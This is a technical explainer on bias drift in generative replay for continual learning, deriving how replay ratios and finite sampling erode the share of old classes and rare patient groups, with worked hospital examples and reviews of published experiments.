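# Bias drift in generative replay: how self-generated training data departs from the original and what it does to under-represented groups

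## What generative replay is and when it equals training on all the data

Generative replay is a technique for training a machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks when the data from earlier tasks are no longer available. A second model, the generator, learns to imitate the earlier data, and the main model trains on these imitations alongside the real data of each new task, which helps it retain what it learned before. The imitations are never exact, and each new generator learns partly from the previous one's output, so over several rounds the replayed data can move away from the original data. Bias drift occurs when this movement favours some kinds of case over others. It usually does the most harm to classes and groups that were already rare in the original data.

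### Forgetting, and a hospital example

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks when earlier data are no longer available. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. During task *t*, the model has access only to the dataset *D*ₜ, and training adjusts its parameters to lower the average loss (a number measuring how wrong the predictions are) on *D*ₜ alone. Because that objective doesn't include tasks 1 to *t* − 1, training changes the parameters that encoded them. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance on old tasks catastrophic forgetting.

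For example, a classifier might learn to label chest X-rays as disease or no disease by training first on 10,000 images at hospital A, then at hospitals B and C, which have different scanners and patients. Privacy rules keep each hospital's images inside that hospital, so nobody can train the classifier on them again once it has moved on. One group of patients supplied 200 of hospital A's 10,000 images, or 2%.

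A class here is a label that the classifier predicts, either disease or no disease. A group is a set of people or cases that need not correspond to a label. The 2% group contains both sick and healthy patients, and the classifier has no label for it. A developer can count the classes in replayed data by reading the labels, and can ask some generators for a chosen class (conditional replay). Neither helps directly with the group, which could vanish from the replayed data while both classes kept the right share of the dataset.

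The obvious way to prevent forgetting is joint training, which means keeping all the data and training on it together. Guo and colleagues note that storage costs and privacy often rule this out. In medicine, privacy is usually the main obstacle, as Oh and Shin (2025) point out for hospital imaging in *UniPrompt-CL*.

Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-incremental White Blood Cell Classification with Privacy-aware Continual Learning*, tested a case close to the X-ray example on real data. Their classifier sorted images of white blood cells into three types. It was trained on four datasets in sequence, each from a different clinical centre, two of blood smears and two of bone marrow. With features from ResNet50, a standard image network, plain fine-tuning on one centre after another ended at an average accuracy of 60.2% across the four, while joint training reached 87.9%.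 Replay has to close this gap of nearly 28 points without access to the old images.

### From pseudorehearsal to a learned generator

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995 Anthony Robins, in *Catastrophic forgetting, rehearsal and pseudorehearsal*, proposed a way to rehearse old material without storing it. His method feeds made-up inputs into the trained network, records its responses, and mixes these input-response pairs into the next round of training. The new network learns the new task while reproducing the old network's behaviour on the made-up inputs. Robins called this pseudorehearsal, a name that García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026) still use as a synonym for generative replay in *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*.

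Random noise works well enough as the made-up input for very simple tasks, such as pairing binary patterns, but not for images. A grid of random pixels never looks like an X-ray, so the recorded responses preserve the network's behaviour on inputs unlike any patient's scan. In a test on handwritten digits in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), replaying random noise paired with the old network's responses did not reduce forgetting.

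Shin and colleagues' remedy was to learn what the old inputs looked like, using a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network tries to tell those images from real ones, and each improves against the other. The generator produces the replay samples, and a separate model, the solver, does the task itself. In the hospital example, their procedure works as follows.

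1. At hospital A, train a generator on the images and a solver on the images with their real diagnoses. Then leave the images behind.
2. At hospital B, draw synthetic images from A's generator and label each one with the output of A's solver.
3. Mix these with B's real images, so that a fraction *r* of the training signal comes from real data and 1 − *r* from replay.
4. Train a new solver on the labelled mixture, and a new generator on the images in it.
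5. Carry only the new generator and solver to hospital C, and repeat.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round. By the time the classifier trains at hospital C, the only data representing hospital A are synthetic samples from a generator that learned hospital A's data from earlier synthetic samples.

Write *S*ᵢ(*x*) for the answer that the *i*-th solver gives to input *x*, *G*ᵢ₋₁ for the previous generator, and *L* for the loss. The solver's training loss is

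$$L_{\text{train}} = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S_i(x),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S_i(x'),S_{i-1}(x'))\big]$$

What anyone cares about is performance on real patients, old and new. Shin and colleagues write that separately, as a test loss:

$$L_{\text{test}} = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S_i(x),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{past}}}\big[L(S_i(x),y)\big]$$

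The first terms are identical. The second terms differ in two places. In training, the old inputs come from the generator instead of from the real past data *D*_past, and the answers come from the old solver instead of from the doctors who made the diagnoses. Adding and subtracting the old solver's answers on real past inputs separates the two:

$$L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}} = (1-r)\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{past}}}\big[L(S_i(x),y)-L(S_i(x),S_{i-1}(x))\big]}_{\text{wrong labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{past}}}\big[L(S_i(x),S_{i-1}(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S_i(x'),S_{i-1}(x'))\big]}_{\text{wrong inputs}}\Big)$$

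A perfect generator removes the second part and leaves the first untouched.

### The argument that replay equals joint training

Shin and colleagues claim that training with generative replay is equivalent to joint training on all the data when the generator is optimal, and they call the generator's quality "the only constraint" on performance. If they are right, the only way to improve replay is to build a better generator. Their claim depends on four premises, but they state only one of them outright.

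1. Old classes keep their intended weight in the mix.
2. Errors do not accumulate over rounds.
3. The generator reproduces the past inputs.
4. The old solver's labels are right.

If all four assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose the hospitals should count equally. At hospital B, *r* is 1/2, so A and B each carry half the weight. At hospital C, *r* is 1/3. The remaining two thirds come from a generator that, by assumption, reproduces an even mix of A and B, so each of those also gets one third. The same step works for any number of hospitals, with *r* = 1/*i* at the *i*-th. The replay distribution (the samples and labels that the learner replays) then matches the real past data. Adding the current hospital's data gives the original distribution, which is all the real data met so far with each task at its intended weight, so the solver minimises the joint-training loss.

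The word "intended" in the first premise leaves open how to weight the old tasks. In the blood-cell study, the centre in Aachen supplied 592 of 28,016 training images, so pooling all the images gives it a weight of about 2.1%. But Kumari and colleagues score their classifiers by averaging accuracy over the four centres, which gives Aachen a weight of one quarter. A replay scheme can match only one of these weightings, and someone has to choose which. The two loss functions above don't settle the choice, because the same *r* appears in both and *D*_past can contain the old tasks in any proportion.

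The second and third premises are related, because a perfect generator would leave no input errors to accumulate. Real generators are only approximately right, so the practical question is whether small errors stay small after five or ten rounds or compound.

The old solver's labels don't have to match each patient's true diagnosis. The old solver only has to return the correct probabilities (for example, disease in 70% of patients with a certain kind of shadow), and the new solver has to learn from those probabilities in full. The expected loss is then the same as with real diagnoses, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is linear in the target. But the probabilities have to be correct for every kind of patient, including a group that made up only 200 of the 10,000 training images.

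The equivalence is also about averages. Hospital A's expected loss is 0.98 times the loss on the majority plus 0.02 times the loss on the small group. If the premises hold only approximately, replay will come close to joint training on that average, but the model could still do very badly on the small group, because that group's errors are multiplied by 0.02. The next four sections test the premises in the order above.

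### What the early experiments can establish

As a preliminary check, Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five solvers on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images. The first solver learned from real data. Each later generator-solver pair started from scratch and learned only from the previous pair's output. The five solvers' accuracy on the real test images was, in order, 98.81%, 98.64%, 98.58%, 98.53% and 98.56%. Shin and colleagues concluded that knowledge passes down the chain without loss.

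On average, that is nearly true. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the whole decline amounts to 25 more mistakes than the original 119. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.11 points, so part of the decline could be chance. The result reasonably demonstrates that a solver can go through four handovers without losing much accuracy.

But the same 25 mistakes would matter more if they all fell on one small group. A group making up 2% of the test set would have 200 images, so 25 errors would lower its accuracy by 12.5 points while barely changing the overall accuracy. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment could not have detected it, since the ten digits are about equally common and Shin and colleagues report only one overall accuracy per solver. The chain also involved no new tasks, so nothing competed with the old digits for weight, and MNIST digits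 are among the easiest images to imitate.

Their harder tests included new tasks. In one, the network learned the digits two at a time over five tasks, and generative replay ended close to the upper bound while an ordinary network forgot everything but the latest pair. The upper bound came from "exact replay", in which the learner rehearses real past images paired with the old solver's predictions. Generative replay used the same kind of label, so the comparison shows that synthetic images did about as well as real ones but doesn't measure the effect of the labels. Shin and colleagues also report that accuracy fell somewhat when they repeated the two-at-a-time test on photographs of house numbers, and they concede that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality.

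The blood-cell study offers a better comparison because it measures replay against true joint training. Kumari and colleagues replay features rather than images. For each centre that supplied data, they keep ten cluster centres in feature space and sample new points around them. Half of every training batch is replay, labelled by the previous model. With ResNet50 features, this raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 77.9%, compared with 87.9% for joint training. With UNI, a much larger network pretrained on pathology images, replay raised accuracy from 80.3% to 90.5%, compared with 92.8% for joint training.

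So replay recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to forgetting in the first case and about four fifths in the second, which is a large benefit but still falls short of training on all the data. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much of the shortfall comes from the inputs, the labels or the fixed half-and-half mix. They also don't show how the loss was distributed within each centre, where a group could have fared much worse than the average.

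### How replay differs from training on synthetic web text

A better-known worry is that language models will learn from web pages written by earlier language models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named the resulting degradation model collapse. In this process, each generation's output contaminates the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, which hold the improbable content. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has far less variety. Below, model collapse means the progressive loss of rare content and diversity when models train on earlier models' output.

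Generative replay has the same loop, but its setting differs in ways that help in some respects and hurt in others. On the web, people keep adding new text alongside the synthetic text, and anyone who saved an old copy of the web still has it. Access to real data can help a lot. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's output, retaining a random 10% of the original data at each generation kept the degradation minor. In replay, old tasks normally receive no new real data. Hospital C's images are real, but they show hospital C's patients, so they cannot correct errors in what the generator has learned about hospital A's patients.

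The damage Shumailov and colleagues describe, however, comes from *indiscriminate* use of generated content. In continual learning, the developer knows exactly which samples are synthetic and how many are used, and can therefore weight, filter or rebalance them. This is much harder with scraped text of unknown origin.

Old data are sometimes still available. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that started from the openly published Nemotron 3 Super. Because Nemotron's post-training data are public, the training mix combines original data with samples that Nemotron generated. More often, developers lack that option. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, presents synthetic samples as the fallback when privacy or access restrictions make the original data unavailable.

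### Where replay is in use now

The most favourable recent evidence for the equivalence claim comes from language models. A language model already generates text like its training text, so it can be both generator and solver. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model of 205 million parameters on general educational text and then fine-tuned it on mathematics. Replaying the model's own samples was about as effective at preventing forgetting as replaying the real text. The best results came from penalising any change from the old model's full next-word probabilities, which is the case of learning from complete probabilities described above.

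They got a similar result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small public chat model whose original training data are not available. Given only a start-of-text token, the model produced samples resembling its pretraining data. Keeping its predictions on those samples steady while it learned a hardware description language almost eliminated forgetting.

The main experiments, however, involve only one step from old data to new, so errors had little chance to build up, and the results are averages over text or broad benchmarks. Marek and colleagues also found a limit that replay data cannot overcome. A tiny model that had trained on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter had no spare capacity, and it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Joint training would not have prevented this either, so a model can still forget even when replay matches joint training.

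In robotics the gap is still wide. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) introduces REGEN, a method for robot controllers that predict both their next actions and the camera images that will follow. To rehearse an old task, REGEN gives the controller the old task's written instruction and a real starting image from the *new* task. The controller then predicts actions and images step by step, using its own predicted images as input, until it predicts that the task is complete. These images and actions form a synthetic demonstration. The controller trains on ten synthetic demonstrations per old task, together with the real demonstrations of the new one.

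Govind and colleagues measure forgetting as the average percentage of an earlier task's success rate that later training destroys. These are their results on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Training method | Forgetting, object tasks | Forgetting, goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no replay | 82.6% | 100% |
| REGEN | 26.1% | 44.9% |
| Replay of old policies run in the simulator | 3.0% | 15.4% |
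| Replay of stored human demonstrations | 4.8% | 7.2% |

(A second comparison in the same paper gives 38.7% for REGEN on the goal tasks.) In the third row, the replay also came from learned policies rather than people, but the simulator drew the images, and most of the forgetting went away. So the weakness lies mainly in what the controller generates. Its synthetic images got worse with every stage of training, which is the accumulation that the second premise rules out. The actions, which serve as labels here, were often wrong too. At the first stage, 83% of the generated attempts appeared to succeed, but only 42% did when the simulator carried out the same actions.

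A detector of faked face photographs has to keep up with new forgery tools without forgetting the old ones. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) were the first to try generative replay for this, in *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*. A replayed "real" face is itself synthetic, so its label is false in the one respect the detector is supposed to learn. They compared four replay generators with similar scores on a standard measure of image quality. Detection stayed accurate when the replay generator worked differently from the forgery tool, and got worse when the two were alike, because the same telltale traces then appeared under both labels. The harm came mostly from the replayed real faces, not the replayed fakes.

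## How old classes lose share when replay is not balanced

The first premise of the equivalence argument is that old classes keep their intended weight in the mix. Even with a perfect generator, older tasks lose share if the learner mixes new and replayed data in the same ratio at every round, because the replayed fraction stays fixed while being divided among more tasks.

### The share of a task after several rounds

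Suppose that each generator reproduces its training data exactly, and that the learner draws so many samples that chance plays no part. Write *q*ᵢ for the distribution of task *i*'s real data and *p*ᵢ for the distribution of the mixture on which the *i*-th generator and solver train. A fraction *r* of every mixture is new. The rest comes from the previous generator by unconditional replay, which means sampling without specifying a class. Then

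$$p_1 = q_1,\qquad p_i = r\,q_i + (1-r)\,p_{i-1}$$

and repeated substitution gives

$$p_t = (1-r)^{t-1}q_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{t} r(1-r)^{t-j}q_j$$

The first task's share after *t* tasks is (1 − *r*)^(*t*−1). Every later task starts with share *r*, and each task after it multiplies that share by 1 − *r*.

If ten tasks each add one new class, and each task after the first uses equal amounts of new and replayed data (*r* = 1/2), the first class ends with a share of (1/2)⁹, which is 1/512 or about 0.2%, instead of an equal share of 10%. The tenth class has 50%, the ninth 25% and the eighth 12.5%. If the learner trains on 6,000 new images and 6,000 replayed ones at the tenth task, only about 23 of the 12,000 show the first class.

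A smaller *r* slows the decay but doesn't produce equal shares. With *r* = 0.1, the first class still has a 39% share after ten tasks, while the second has 4% and the newest has 10%. The first class is over-represented because it initially made up the whole dataset, and it would not fall below an equal share until the 35th task. Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026) derive the same weights in *Trajectory Replay* and conclude that a constant ratio discounts old tasks rather than balancing them. Equal shares require *r* = 1/*i* at the *i*-th task, which is the schedule assumed in the equivalence argument.

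A small share leads to errors even in a solver that learns its training distribution perfectly. Such a solver gives each class a probability proportional to the class's share multiplied by the likelihood of the image within that class. With shares of 1/512 for the first class and 1/2 for the tenth, it favours the first only when the image is more than 256 times as likely under the first class as under the tenth. It can still recognise images that could only belong to the first class, so the errors occur on ambiguous images. A real solver trained on only 23 examples of the first class will usually do worse. *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a software library for continual learning, describes the same bias towards new classes when training combines a few replayed examples with many new ones.

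### Unconditional and conditional replay

Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning*, studied the problem on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format. In their hardest sequence, each of ten tasks adds one class of about 6,000 training images. With unconditional replay, which they call marginal replay, the old solver labels the generated images. Conditional replay lets the learner choose each image's class before generating it, so it doesn't need the solver's labels and can generate every old class equally often.

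They plotted the mix of classes that an unconditional generator produced after all ten tasks under three replay rules. With *N* new images per task, the learner replayed *N* images for each old task, *N* images in total, or 0.1*N* images for each old task. Only *N* per old task kept the classes balanced. With less replay, the oldest classes became "strongly under-represented".

The recurrence above gives the shares that perfect generators would produce. In the conditional column, the learner draws the old classes evenly.

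| Images replayed at each new task | First class, unconditional | First class, conditional | Newest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* per old task | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *N* in total | 0.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 0.1*N* per old task | 0.001% | 5.3% | 52.6% |

With 0.1*N* images replayed per old task, replay supplies only 9% of the mixture at the second task, and that early loss carries over into every later round. At the tenth task the learner replays 5,400 images, but the expected number showing the first class is 0.12, so most likely none do.

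The accuracy results fit these figures. Unconditional replay was slightly more accurate than conditional replay when the learner replayed *N* images per old task, but conditional replay was more accurate when it replayed a tenth as many. The loss of share is a more likely cause of this advantage than mistakes by the old solver, which conditional replay also avoids, because unconditional replay used the old solver's labels in both cases and did well with ample replay.

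Replaying *N* images per old task keeps old classes from losing share, but the learner then has to generate (*t* − 1)*N* images at task *t*. Over ten tasks that comes to 45*N*, or 270,000 images, against 54,000 if it replays *N* images in total at each new task. Over a hundred tasks the ratio is fifty to one. *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) likewise states that generative replay needs a fixed amount of memory, but that the computation for each new task grows with the number of tasks so far.

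Lesort and colleagues present conditional replay as the solution, since it can produce a balanced set of old classes from a fixed number of samples. This balances the old classes with each other, but the newest class is still too large, as the table shows, because it brings *N* real images while all the old classes together get *N* replayed ones. Each old class's share shrinks roughly as 1/(2*t*) instead of halving at each step, which is far better but still not balanced. To reach balance, the learner has to use fewer new images, give them less weight, or replay more old ones.

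### How much accuracy balancing recovers

*Adiabatic Replay for Continual Learning* (Krawczyk and Gepperth, 2023) explains that when the generator and solver are deep networks, both are prone to catastrophic forgetting, so they have to rehearse everything they know at every task, in the right proportions. The paper also notes that, unless the generator is conditional, the learner depends on it to produce the old classes equally often.

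In their experiments, a learner with an unconditional generator trained first on 20 classes from E-MNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, and then on five more classes one at a time. Accuracy on the first 20 classes was 92% after the first task. After all six tasks, it was 76% when the amount of replay grew in proportion to the number of old classes, and 11% when replay only matched the amount of new data. With a perfect generator, replay that only matched the new data would leave the first 20 classes with 1/32 of the final training mixture, or about 0.16% per class, compared with 4% per class in a balanced mixture.

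Balancing saved 65 of the 81 points that fixed replay lost. The old classes' share of the training data may not explain the whole difference, because the balanced learner also trained on more samples for more steps. Balanced replay still lost 16 points, so keeping the proportions right does not by itself preserve the old classes.

Krawczyk and Gepperth's method, adiabatic replay, does not try to balance the old classes. It models the data as a mixture of 400 simple clusters. Each new image triggers replay of similar old ones, and training changes only the clusters nearby. When the digit 9 arrives, for example, the model replays mostly 4s and no 0s, because learning 9s does not interfere with what it has learned about 0s. On the E-MNIST sequence, accuracy on the first 20 classes fell only from 72% to 63% with a fixed amount of replay. A class can therefore be retained without replay if the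 model keeps what it has learned about that class separate from the rest. The drawback was a much weaker model at the start, and Krawczyk and Gepperth doubt that the simple version could handle colour photographs.

*An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, a later and broader comparison by Krawczyk and Gepperth, used conditional generators throughout. One sequence started with 20 E-MNIST classes and added ten more, one at a time. When replayed samples made up a fixed half of the training data, the best generator for that sequence reached a final accuracy of 44%, against 89% for joint training. At the last task, the newest class had 50% of the data and each of the 29 old classes had about 1.7%. Generator errors over ten rounds of replay must also have lowered the accuracy.

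Krawczyk and Gepperth also tried a correction that takes less computation. It keeps the number of samples fixed but, when training on task *i*, multiplies the loss on new data by 1/*i* and the loss on replayed data by (*i* − 1)/*i*. In expectation this gives every task equal weight. It sometimes matched balanced replay but generally did worse, perhaps because a few heavily weighted samples show less of the old data's variety than many lightly weighted ones. Balanced replay worked best on nearly all the task sequences, most clearly where tasks brought unequal numbers of classes. They add that in most papers on replay with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, it is unclear which strategy was used. Readers of those papers can't tell how much of the reported forgetting comes from the generator and how much from the mixing ratio.

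### The same decay in a language model

Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) applied generative replay to language tasks in *LAMOL*. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions and to write new training examples, each with a context, a question and an answer. The model starts writing an example when it is given a special token. Before learning a task with |*T*ᵢ| examples, the model writes γ|*T*ᵢ| examples of earlier tasks, then trains on both sets together. The sampling ratio γ therefore corresponds to *r* = 1/(1 + γ), whatever the size of the tasks.

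If all tasks share one generation token, replay is not conditioned on the task, and the old tasks' share of the training data shrinks with each new task. Sun and colleagues give the example of γ = 0.01, where the first task makes up about 1% of the data when the model trains on the second task and about 0.01% when it trains on the third. These figures match the formula, which gives 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, and then its square, 0.0098%. To prevent this decline, they give each task its own token. Before training on task *i*, the model generates γ|*T*ᵢ|/(*i* − 1) examples of each of the *i* − 1 earlier tasks.

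They tested both versions on five tasks, ranging from 87,599 examples of question answering down to 2,536 of restaurant-booking dialogue. These are the average scores after the last task:

| Training method | Largest task first | Smallest task first |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no replay | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| γ = 0.05, shared token | 69.6 | 63.2 |
| γ = 0.05, task tokens | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| γ = 0.2, shared token | 73.1 | 73.0 |
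| γ = 0.2, task tokens | 74.3 | 76.9 |
| γ = 0.05, real old examples | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Joint training | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Task tokens helped in every comparison here. They helped most, by 12 points, when replay was scarce and the small tasks came first. With γ = 0.05, the formula gives the first task 0.0005% of the data at the fifth task with a shared token, and 1.2% with task tokens. These shares don't depend on task order, but task tokens added only 2 points when the large tasks came first. A small share probably does more harm when the model then trains for a long time on a large new task.

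The shared token worked surprisingly well, perhaps partly because LAMOL keeps training the same network instead of starting a new one, so the old tasks are still partly in its parameters even when the data hardly contain them. This can be checked against counts from Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) in *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning*. They trained LAMOL on two tasks in six different orders and classified the examples it generated before learning a third. With γ = 0.05, the formula predicts that 4.8% will belong to the first task. The total over the six orders was 85 of 1,584 (5.4%), but single orders varied from 3 of 346 (0.9%) to 27 of 126 (21%). With γ = 0.2, the prediction is 16.7%, but the total was 26% and every order was above the prediction. The formula predicts the average fairly well at low γ and underestimates it at higher γ, and it predicts single runs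 poorly.

The same counts show that LAMOL doesn't always generate examples of the requested task. With γ = 0.05, only 43% of the examples generated from the first task's token belonged to that task, and in the worst task order only 11 of 160 did. With γ = 0.2, the overall share rose to 89%. Sun and colleagues had already noticed this problem and called it "chaos"; for example, the token for film reviews could be followed by a question from another task. Wang and colleagues largely fixed it by having the model generate the question before the context, since the question usually identifies the task, and by giving it extra training on replayed questions. Conditional replay therefore balances the old classes only if the generator produces the classes requested, so the generated examples should be counted by the class they belong to.

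### Groups that recur, and groups hidden inside a class

The classes discussed so far each belong to one task. A group that appears in every task keeps its expected share. If the group makes up a share *g* of each task's data, its expected share of the next mixture is *rg* + (1 − *r*)*g* = *g*, whatever the value of *r*. In the hospital example, a group that supplies 2% of the images at hospitals A, B and C keeps an expected share of 2%. Its actual share can still fall by chance when the number of samples is finite, as the next section explains.

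This protection preserves the number of images in the group, but not what they look like. With *r* = 1/2, hospital A's images make up a quarter of the mixture, and a quarter of the group's images, by the time the classifier reaches hospital C. If A's scanner shows the disease differently in these patients, the classifier gradually loses that knowledge even though the group's overall share does not change.

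Now suppose that the group visits only hospital A, where it makes up 2% of the disease images, and that the developer uses conditional replay to keep disease and no-disease images at half the data each. At hospital B, half of the disease images are new and half are replayed, so the group's share of the disease class falls to 1%. At hospital C it falls to 0.5%, even though each class still makes up half the data.

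Part of this fall would happen under joint training too. Pooling equal amounts of data from the three hospitals would reduce the group to 0.67% of the disease class, because two hospitals without such patients have joined. The bias is the difference between that 0.67% and the 0.5% under replay, which is small after three hospitals. After ten, joint training would leave the group with 0.2% and replay with 0.004%, or one disease image in 25,600. Generating a fixed quota of images from the group would prevent this, but only if the generator has a label for the group.

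The usual benchmarks make this kind of loss hard to see because each class appears in only one task, so balancing the classes also balances the tasks. Medical data seldom follow this pattern, because every hospital contributes data from patients with and without the disease.

### Choosing *r* means choosing whose errors count

The solver minimises a weighted sum of its losses on the different tasks, with each task weighted by its share of the mixture. The choice of *r* therefore determines how much an error on an old task matters compared with an error on a new one. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this when they make the ratio depend on "the desired importance of a new task compared to the older tasks".

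As with the blood-cell centres, "equal weight" can mean several things. In the E-MNIST sequence with 20 classes followed by five single ones, equal weight for each task gives the last class 16.7% of the final mixture and each of the first 20 classes 0.8%. Equal weight for each class gives them all 4%, so 96% of the final mixture has to be replay. A third option is to weight classes by how often they occur in practice, but Krawczyk and Gepperth point out that these frequencies may be unknown, which is why people usually assume that classes are equally common. For a rare disease, that assumption greatly overstates how common the disease is, though it may be a sensible way to avoid missed diagnoses.

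Giving old tasks less weight can also be reasonable. For example, images from a scanner that hospital A has replaced should perhaps count for less. But if hospital A still uses that scanner, the same weighting shifts errors to its patients, including any group that only hospital A treats.

Developers often choose the replay ratio by validation score. Palma and colleagues tested several ratios at each task and kept the one that gave the best image quality over all the classes seen so far. With ordinary generative replay, they ended up with less replay than equal task weights require, apparently because the replayed images were poor and adding more of them lowered the score. A weak generator can therefore reduce the old classes' weight in training as well as the quality of their replayed images.

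They ran the same comparison with trajectory replay, their own method, in which the new generator imitates the old one's intermediate steps instead of its finished images. On Fashion-MNIST, image quality was nearly the same, with an error score of 21.1 for the tuned ratio and 22.1 for equal task weights. But the tuned ratio left the classes further from their correct proportions, with a divergence of 0.19 against 0.07 for equal weights. These figures are averages of three rather noisy runs, but equal weights also gave better class proportions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, though with some loss of image quality. A developer who looks only at the overall quality score would choose the tuned ratio in both cases and would not see which classes had lost share.

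## How finite sampling removes rare groups

The second premise of the equivalence argument, that errors do not accumulate over rounds, can fail even if every generator makes flawless images and reproduces the shares in its training sample exactly. A rare group can still disappear because each generator learns from a finite sample, and by chance some samples contain proportionally fewer of the group's images than the data they were drawn from.

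### A share that wanders

Leave new tasks aside for the moment and follow one group through repeated replay. In every round the learner draws *N* samples from the current generator and trains the next generator on them. If the group's share is *p*ₜ, the number of its samples in the next round, *n*ₜ₊₁, follows a binomial distribution, and the next share is simply the observed frequency:

$$n_{t+1}\sim\text{Binomial}(N,p_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{n_{t+1}}{N}$$

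The expected new share equals the old share, so sampling favours no group on average. But each round adds variance of *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)/*N*. In the hospital example, the group starts at 2%. With *N* = 1,000, the expected number of its images in the first round is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the round contains only 15, the next generator has a share of 1.5%, and the expected number in the following round is also 15. The share has no tendency to return to 2%, because the learner no longer has the original images. The standard deviation of the share is 0.44 percentage points after one round and about 1.4 after ten.

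Once a round contains none of a group's images, no later generator can produce any. If the group's share is *p*, the chance that a round of *N* samples contains none of its images is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a 2% group, that is about two in a billion with 1,000 samples and 1.8% with 200. With 1,000 samples, a 2% group therefore almost never disappears in a single round, and its share drifts down before it is lost.

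Population geneticists call this process the Wright-Fisher model. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, describe it as a population of fixed size in which each generation is a random sample, with replacement, of the one before. The random change in the frequencies of gene variants is called genetic drift, and it is faster in smaller populations. In the paper's simulations, two variants started out equally common. Within the time simulated, one variant took over in every run with a population of 10, in some runs with 100, and in none with larger populations.

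Without new variants or outside arrivals, one variant eventually takes over, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its starting share. A group that starts at 2% therefore has a 98% chance of vanishing and a 2% chance of becoming the whole dataset. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 simulated runs with 100 samples per round and a starting share of 20%. Each run ended with that share at either zero or 100%.

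### How many rounds a group lasts

Eventual loss matters little if it takes a million rounds. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derived a simple formula for the timing. The probability that a group with initial share *p* is gone by round *t* is

$$P(\text{gone by round }t)\approx e^{-2Np/t}$$

The group starts with about *Np* samples. Each leaves a random number of copies in the next round, one on average, with a variance close to 1. Those copies are copied in turn, so every original sample starts a line of descent. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (Dawson, 2017) presents a theorem of Kolmogorov that gives the probability that such a line survives for *t* rounds as about 2/*t* when *t* is large. While the group is small, its lines hardly affect each other, so the probability that all of them die out within *t*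 rounds is roughly (1 − 2/*t*)^(*Np*), which is close to exp(−2*Np*/*t*).

Benati and colleagues derived the formula differently. For small *p*, they approximated the variance per round as *p*/*N*. They then replaced the separate rounds with continuous random motion and applied William Feller's 1951 result for the time at which such a motion first reaches zero.

For a group with a 2% share, the formula gives these probabilities of loss:

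| Samples per round | Group's expected images in the first round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 45% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 200 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

Sample size and a group's share affect its risk of disappearing only through their product, the number of images of that group. A 2% group among 1,000 samples and a 0.2% group among 10,000 run the same risk because both have 20 images. A group with twice as many images can go through twice as many rounds before reaching the same risk.

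Suresh and colleagues found the same pattern by working with the separate rounds directly. In their analysis, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. They also proved an upper limit on the probability of loss. For a 2% group after ten rounds, the limit is 3.2% with 1,000 samples and 50% with 200, slightly above the figures from the formula.

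They conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are plentiful, which is true for groups of reasonable size. Under the formula, a group that starts with more than 23 images has less than a 1% risk of disappearing over ten rounds. Few continual learners run for many more rounds than that, so sampling alone mainly endangers groups with a few dozen images or fewer.

But parts of a group can be that small even when the group is not. Suppose 10 of the group's 20 images show disease. The chance that those 10 leave no copies is 14% after ten rounds and 61% after forty, compared with 2% and 37% for the whole group. If they leave none, the classifier would train only on images of healthy people from this group. Conditional replay by class would not prevent this, just as it would not prevent the loss of share.

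Having many small groups also raises the chance of losing at least one. If ten groups of 20 images each are treated as independent, that chance is 17% after ten rounds and 99% after forty.

### Tests of the formula

Benati and colleagues first checked the formula by simulating the sampling process without a neural network. They used 100 states of unequal probability, drew a million samples per round, and recorded when the first state disappeared. Over 1,000 trials, this took 45.6 rounds on average, against a prediction of 46.4, and the formula also fitted the whole distribution of times. A state disappeared this early despite the million samples per round, probably because the rarest states started with only some tens of samples.

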